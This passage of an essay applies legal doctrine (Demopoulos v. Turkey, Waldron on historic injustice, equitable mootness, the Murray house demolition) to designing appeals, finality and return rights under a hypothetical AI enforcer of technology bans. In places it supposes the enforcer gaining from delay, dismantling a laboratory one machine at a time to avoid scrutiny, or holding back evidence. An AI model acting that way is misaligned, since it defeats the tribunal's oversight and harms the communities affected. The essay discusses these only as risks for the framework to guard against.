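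In *Demopoulos v. Turkey* (2010), the court held that this was an adequate remedy and that Greek Cypriot owners had to use it before applying to the court. The judges thought it would be arbitrary to order the return of every property after about 35 years, and they would not oblige a government to evict large numbers of people. They reasoned that property can generally be valued, so payment could be a fair remedy.

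They also distinguished owning a house from having a home there, which requires real and continuing ties. One applicant had left as a small child and lived elsewhere for nearly all her life, so the family house was no longer her home, even though she might inherit a share of it. If this test applied to the Chagos Islanders, it would exclude most of those alive today, because they were born in exile.

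The owners objected that the ruling let Turkey benefit from its own wrong. Turkey had controlled the north throughout, and people had moved into the houses under its protection. The court replied, in effect, that it could not ignore the families living there. Both sides had a point, and the philosophical argument about time helps distinguish their arguments.

### When circumstances change

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that an injustice can stop requiring the return of what was taken, even if it was never put right. Part of his argument is that property deserves protection largely because people build their lives around it. After several generations, the descendants of those who lost the land have built their lives around other things, and the descendants of those who took it may have built theirs around the land. Waldron allows that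 some claims fade more slowly, such as a people's claim to its burial grounds.

The other part of Waldron's argument concerns changed circumstances. In his example, several groups live on a savanna, each with its own waterhole and plenty to drink. One group greedily forces its way into another's waterhole, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except that one. The owners would now have to share it with anyone who was thirsty, so the intruders are entitled to stay. Waldron says circumstances have superseded the injustice. He claims only that this can happen, and whether it has in a given place depends on the facts.

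One objection is that this rewards delay. An enforcer that knows a tribunal won't evict settled families can fill the town with newcomers and drag out the appeal. In the invented example, it would gain 60 newcomers a year.

This problem doesn't arise in the waterhole story because nobody caused the drought. Suppose instead that the intruders had poisoned all the other waterholes. Their children would still need water, and the owners would still have to let the children drink. But the intruders who did the poisoning would owe the owners for every litre. A wrongdoer's actions can therefore give innocent people new claims without cancelling the wrongdoer's debt. In *Demopoulos*, the court had good reason to protect the families in the houses, but it doesn't follow that their arrival reduced Turkey's obligations.

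Waldron's argument is even weaker as a defence of Britain in the outer Chagos islands, where there are no newcomers to protect. The islanders' ties have weakened and the buildings have collapsed, but both changes followed from the expulsion. Diego Garcia is a harder case because of the base. But Britain removed the islanders to make way for it, so the need for a base is hardly a change of circumstance.

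Newcomers' claims also differ. Someone who took a house knowing that an appeal was pending accepted the risk of losing it, but a child born there did not. The tribunal seldom has to choose between all the original residents and all the newcomers, because a town has spare land and some newcomers will leave if the operator offers them a better house elsewhere. When an original family and a newer one want the same house and neither will accept another, the tribunal has to compare what each would lose. The original family should usually win after a year but often won't after 30, and if it loses, the operator should build it a house as near to the old one as possible.

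### Making return possible

Most of what a right of return requires has to be in place before the enforcer moves anyone. The tribunal should hold a register of who lived where, with copies of land titles and school rolls, and photographs of each house. The register should also define who counts as a member of the community. If it includes children born after the move, the enforcer can't end the right of return by waiting for the people it moved to die. Someone has to heat and repair the houses, and an inspector who doesn't work for the enforcer should check that this is done.

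Nobody should settle in the town until the appeal is over and the residents have had time to go back. This ban does little harm, because the enforcer has supposedly found the place too dangerous to live in. If a housing shortage makes an exception unavoidable, the new tenants should sign temporary leases that warn them about the appeal, and the operator should guarantee them another home.

Desire's case shows that people must be able to return for free. An enforcer that paid to move a whole population out can pay to move it back, without waiting for each family to apply. The operator should also support people until the shops and farms are working again. The Chagos Islanders had permission to return for four years, but it was of little use without that kind of help.

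The tribunal's order should describe a result, such as 300 habitable houses and an open school by 1 June, so that nobody can argue about what "facilitate" means. Daily fines did little to hurry the Dutch compensation office. A stronger sanction would be to bar the enforcer from moving any other community, except in a real emergency, until it has completed the return.

Keeping the community together in the meantime is probably the hardest part. The enforcer should house people near one another, keep the same school and council running, and take people on regular visits home when it is safe. The council should keep its legal power to appeal on behalf of the town, so that the claim survives even if many families move away. Some people will be happy in the temporary town and choose to stay. They should be free to do so and still receive compensation, but the enforcer shouldn't be able to cite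 their choice as a reason to keep the others from going home.

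## Finality: when a dispute must end

Finality is the principle that nobody may reopen a decided matter after a certain point. Without it, a town council could keep a case open for decades, and nobody could safely build or lend money in the town until the case ended. A community that wins its appeal wants to rebuild its laboratory without wondering whether the enforcer will make the same accusation next year. Judges who rehear an old case keep new ones waiting. And if a violator could appeal every loss, it could postpone enforcement forever.

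More review doesn't always produce better answers. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that if there were a court above the US Supreme Court, it would overturn many of the Supreme Court's reversals of state courts. Some court still has to make the final ruling, even though that ruling may be wrong.

### Final judgments and irreversible acts

A judgment can be final while the act that carries it out remains easy to undo. If a community misses the deadline to appeal a fine, the treasury could still return the money the next day. The opposite happened in Philadelphia, where the city demolished Van's house within days but his case lasted another three years.

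A court can also settle a dispute long before anyone carries out the ruling. In 2017 an Irish judge ruled that the owners of a building in Carlow had needed planning permission to demolish it. In March 2026 another judge was still criticising delays in restoring the building, according to Western People's *Judge criticises delays in restoring Carlow building demolished without permission*.

Finality can make an act irreversible. A device in the enforcer's vault may be undamaged, but once the judgment against its owners is final, nobody has a duty to return it. Unlike destruction by fire, this obstacle comes from a rule that the framework can change. It could let the tribunal reopen the case for as long as the device exists.

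### Deciding once, appealing once

Most legal systems stop a losing party from bringing the same claim again, even if the first court was wrong. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), shoppers brought seven lawsuits accusing stores of fixing prices, and a judge dismissed them all. The plaintiffs in five of the cases appealed and won the right to continue. Those in the other two filed new lawsuits instead. The US Supreme Court held that they could not benefit from the others' success, because they had let the first judgment become final.

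This is harsh but tolerable in a dispute over shop prices. It would be much worse in the technology case. If two communities lost the same kind of device under the same reading of the ban, and only one appealed and won, the other would go without its device for as long as the framework lasted. A ruling on what the ban means should therefore apply to every community from then on, including those that never appealed.

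In US federal courts, a party generally can't appeal until the trial court has finished the whole case, so that one lawsuit doesn't produce many appeals. The Supreme Court recognised an exception in *Cohen v. Beneficial Industrial Loan Corp.* (1949). Shareholders with a tiny stake had sued on a company's behalf, and the company wanted them to guarantee $125,000 towards its legal costs, but the trial judge refused to require this. If the company had to wait until the end of the case to appeal, it might win and then find that the shareholders couldn't pay. The justices allowed an immediate appeal when an order conclusively settles an important question, separate from the main dispute, that a later appeal could not effectively review.

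The exception is narrow. It covers defendants who say the Constitution forbids trying them a second time, because the trial itself would violate the right they claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to orders to reveal confidential conversations with lawyers, reasoning that an appeal court could later order a new trial without that evidence.

An AI enforcer might ask for permission to destroy a laboratory while the tribunal is still hearing other charges against the community. If the tribunal grants permission, the community should be able to appeal immediately. A framework that borrowed the *Cohen* rule would have to drop the requirement that the question on appeal be separate from the merits, because the decision to destroy the laboratory depends on much the same evidence as the finding of guilt.

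### When a bankruptcy plan has gone ahead

When an American company reorganises in bankruptcy, a judge approves a plan for its debts and assets. Unless a court grants a stay, the company can carry out the plan during an appeal by paying creditors, issuing shares and taking out new loans. An appeal court may then dismiss the appeal as "equitably moot", meaning that it could still grant some relief but declines to because doing so would be unfair or impractical. In an ordinary moot case, the court can no longer grant any effective relief.

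The doctrine is meant to protect people who took no part in the dispute, such as someone who lends money to the revived company in reliance on the judge's approval of the plan. If an appeal could undo the plan two years later, lenders would charge more or stay away, and fewer companies would survive. Cook (2015), in *Time to Revisit Equitable Mootness*, quotes an appeals court's explanation that the doctrine prevents judges from "unscrambling" complex reorganisations. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, presumes that an appeal is equitably moot once the company has substantially carried out the plan. In September 2025 it upheld a lower court's decision to dismiss an appeal on this ground, according to Selendy Gay's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Confirmation Appeal as Equitably Moot* (2025).

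Some judges have criticized the doctrine, including Frank Easterbrook, who Cook recounts banished the term from his circuit's vocabulary in 1994. Judges invented the doctrine, and Congress has enacted only narrower protections, such as one for people who buy a bankrupt debtor's property in good faith. The American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional association, notes that the doctrine conflicts with the Supreme Court's view that federal courts have a "virtually unflagging obligation" to decide cases within their power. The doctrine also gives a company that fears losing an appeal a reason to carry out its plan quickly.

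Some appeals courts have recently narrowed equitable mootness. In a case about the mattress maker Serta Simmons, the Fifth Circuit held that the doctrine doesn't protect parties to the appeal (American Bankruptcy Institute, *Fifth Circuit Holds that Equitable Mootness Doesn’t Protect Parties to the Appeal*). The judges removed an unlawful indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, from a bankruptcy plan that had already taken effect. The winning side's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) says that everyone affected was a party to the appeal and that the change left the rest of the plan intact. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *In Serta Case, Fifth Circuit Doubles Down On Limitation Of Equitable Mootness*, the Third Circuit has also narrowed the doctrine, while the Second still applies it.

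In 2026 the Fourth Circuit refused to apply the doctrine to a man with four creditors and about $115,000 of debt. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Bankruptcy- Bankruptcy court didn’t err in rejecting debtor’s plan* (2026) reports that the court had upheld the doctrine only in more complex cases. The judges then considered his appeal and ruled against him, partly because his paperwork was inaccurate (Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Bankruptcy* (2026)), which shows that hearing a weak appeal need not disturb the earlier decision.

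A stay would prevent the problem, but it can be hard to get. In June 2026 a federal district court refused to stay the reorganisation of Del Monte Foods. Jakubowski (2026), in *District Court Denies Stay of Del Monte Confirmation Order*, reports that the court held that the risk of equitable mootness alone was not irreparable harm, and that ordinary remedies could compensate the objecting lenders. This reasoning works only if a later court will award compensation. If a tribunal lets an AI enforcer proceed on the ground that a remedy will remain, it should not later refuse that remedy because the enforcer has finished.

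### Acting at one's own risk

People who act knowing that a case is pending have a weaker claim to rely on the result. In 1991 Finland asked the International Court of Justice to stop Denmark from building a bridge across the Great Belt, a strait that connects the Baltic with the North Sea, because Finnish shipyards built oil rigs too tall to pass under it. The judges declined to halt the work because the bridge would not block the strait before the end of 1994, and they expected to decide the case by then.

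Denmark had argued that Finland should get only money even if it won. The judges replied that they might still order Denmark to change or dismantle the bridge, and that Denmark should take this into account when deciding whether to continue. Denmark kept building, and in 1992 it paid Finland 90 million kroner to settle the case, so the court never had to decide whether to order the bridge taken down.

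American courts disagree about how far to apply this idea to sales of land. In *In re Egbert Development, LLC* (Clark, 1998), a bank foreclosed on a company's land during the company's appeal and bought it. Judge Clark's panel dismissed the appeal because the company had not obtained a stay, so the bank was entitled to treat the order as final. The Ninth Circuit would have allowed such an appeal, since a court can still act against a buyer who is a party to the appeal. Its approach seems fairer, because the bank knew about the appeal when it bought the land. An outside buyer has a better argument, as in *Henesh v. Board of Commissioners of Gallatin County* (FindLaw), a Montana case in which a third party had bought the disputed lots.

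An enforcer that demolishes a laboratory during an appeal should likewise be unable to use the finished demolition, or the cost of rebuilding, as a defence. But this rule protects the community less than it protected Finland, because Denmark could have taken its bridge down, while nobody can undo a demolition. Making the enforcer act at its own risk is therefore no substitute for waiting until the appeal is decided.

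### How many reviews before demolition?

The enforcer can't wait for every possible appeal, so the framework must set the number of levels of review. In the earlier invented example, ten innocent communities and 200 guilty ones appealed. Suppose each review catches nine out of ten remaining mistakes, and every guilty community continues to appeal. Destroying an innocent laboratory causes a loss of 1,000 units. Sealing a laboratory during each review causes a loss of 30 units if it is innocent and 10 if it is guilty.

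| Review | Innocent communities at the start | Loss avoided | Cost of sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9,000 | 2,300 |
| Second | 1 | 900 | 2,030 |
| Third | 0.1 on average | 90 | 2,003 |

The first review is easily worth the delay, but the second isn't. If each review caught only half the mistakes, a second would prevent a loss of 2,500 units and cause one of 2,150, so a second tribunal is more useful when the first is weak. But if the second judges saw only the same evidence, they would probably miss many of the same mistakes.

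A higher court can reduce the loss from delay by deciding quickly which appeals deserve a full hearing. If a full review takes six months, the loss from two weeks of screening is about 156 units. Screening would be worthwhile even if the judges spotted the last innocent community only one time in four. One full review, followed by a quick decision on whether to allow another, seems a reasonable minimum before an irreversible act.

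### The Murray house

An Irish planning dispute shows how long the process can last, and that people can still be making a last appeal when the bulldozers arrive. In June 2006 Meath County Council refused Chris and Rose Murray permission to build a house at Bohermeen. They built one about twice as large and moved in that December, according to the Supreme Court of Ireland's judgment in *The County Council of Meath -v- Murray & anor* (2017).

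Furminger (2026), in *Planning Enforcement and Murray*, counts ten court decisions in the dispute. The High Court ordered the house removed in 2010 but delayed the order for two years on humanitarian grounds. The Supreme Court dismissed the Murrays' appeal in 2017 and gave them another year. In 2020 they promised a court that they would leave by September 2022. Days before that deadline, they started a new case and obtained an order that stopped the council from acting.

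The couple lost the new case in 2024. *Couple fails to stop demolition of Co Meath home* (The Irish Times, 2025) quotes an appeal judge who called the case and the appeal "artifices calculated to postpone the evil day". The Supreme Court refused a further appeal in November 2025.

The council began demolishing the house on 19 March 2026. That afternoon the couple's solicitor, Neil McNelis, asked the High Court to halt the work because they had applied to the European Court of Human Rights. He said the house was boarded up and "no difficulty to anybody", according to the Irish Examiner's *Demolition of house built without planning set to continue after court ruling*. The Journal's *Contractors move onto site of home built 20 years ago without permission* reports that he also accused the council of trying to demolish the house before the European judges could consider the case.

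In *Ivanova and Cherkezov v. Bulgaria* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that demolishing a couple's unlawfully built home would violate their rights if nobody first considered whether the demolition was proportionate. If the Murrays won on that ground after their house had been demolished, the ruling would come too late to save it.

The council's barrister replied that no rule suspends an Irish court's orders when someone applies to Strasbourg, and that there was no evidence the couple had applied. Judge Richard Humphreys refused to stop the work. He held that enforcing an order doesn't interfere with the right to apply to the European court. He said he would take note immediately if that court asked for a pause, but that in his experience it rarely did so in such cases.

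A broader reason not to make enforcement wait for Strasbourg is that anyone could then delay enforcement of a national court's final decision by applying there, since people normally have to exhaust their national remedies first. Humphreys later added that excusing the Murrays would be unfair to everyone who had obeyed a planning refusal.

In October the couple argued that the demolition should have waited for their European application, according to The Irish Times' *Bohermeen demolition should have been halted pending European court bid, couple claim* (2026). The High Court rejected their claim in November, and Judge David Nolan said their own actions had caused the "whole circus" (The Irish Times, *Couple lose claim that demolition of Meath home built without permission*, 2026).

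The result seems right. The Murrays had already taken two cases to the Supreme Court and had raised their European rights in the first. The Irish Times' *Couple given one year to demolish house built without permission* reports that the judges considered the hardship to the family.

However, waiting years for a European judgment is different from waiting a few days to learn whether the European court will ask for a pause. After 20 years, one more week would have done little harm to the planning system, though guarding the site for that week would not have been trivial. The Irish Times' *Judge told Meath couple have ‘lost everything’ as demolition of home continues* (2026) mentions evidence of threats and a burned-out security van. A framework could give the highest tribunal a fixed few days to ask for a pause and let the enforcer go ahead if it doesn't. It should also set deadlines for judges,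 since the Murrays' first appeal alone took almost seven years.

### A graded rule

These considerations suggest a graded rule, under which the more irreversible an act is, the later finality attaches. Outside emergencies, it might look like this:

| Measure | When the enforcer may act | What later evidence can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A fine | At once | The tribunal can order a refund for ten years |
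| Sealing a laboratory | At once, until a fixed expiry date | The tribunal can lift the seal at any time |
| Moving a town | After one full review | The tribunal can order return, or new houses if others live there |
| Demolishing a laboratory or erasing designs | After one full review and a refusal to allow another | The tribunal can order compensation and correct the record |

The framework should grade acts by the loss that would remain after any remedy, not by irreversibility alone, since filling in a pond may be permanent but trivial. It should also consider the enforcer's whole plan. Otherwise, an enforcer could dismantle a laboratory by removing one machine a week, without taking a step that looked serious. People will disagree about some classifications, as Waghmare and Sufi found with software tools, so doubtful cases should go in the stricter grade.

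A rule like this delays enforcement longest against communities accused of the worst violations, because they face the harshest measures. That is tolerable if a seal contains the danger in the meantime. If it can't, the emergency exception has to apply.

### Evidence found after the act

Courts usually let parties reopen some cases when new evidence appears, but only for a limited time. A party in a US federal civil case generally has a year after the judgment to ask. At the International Court of Justice, a state must apply within six months of discovering a decisive new fact and within ten years of the judgment.

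Ten years would be a very short time under rules that an AI might enforce for millennia. In Britain's Horizon scandal, branch managers' convictions stood for years before the full extent of the software's faults emerged. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of them by statute. Communities under a fixed framework might have no legislature that could do the same, so the tribunal needs the power to reopen old cases.

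Nobody could rely on a judgment if every part of it stayed open forever, but people rely on some parts much more than others. Few outsiders would lose anything if the tribunal cleared a community's name after 50 years, so a finding of guilt should always be open to correction. A family that has bought a house needs certainty much sooner. Claims for money from the operator could fall in between, with a time limit that starts when the community learns of the evidence, since the enforcer may have been holding that evidence.

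The tribunal would still need a way to turn away people who return every year with a minor discovery. It could require evidence that the community could not reasonably have found earlier and that would probably have changed the result. The Murrays' second case would have failed this test because the High Court concluded that their new evidence would not have affected the planning refusals, according to the Meath Chronicle's *The rise and fall of a family home*.

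An AI enforcer could do much of the searching for past errors itself. If engineers discovered that a type of sensor had been faulty for 30 years, the enforcer could check every past case that relied on it, probably within hours. The framework should require it to do this and report what it finds to the tribunal and the affected communities, who may never have known which sensor was used as evidence against them.
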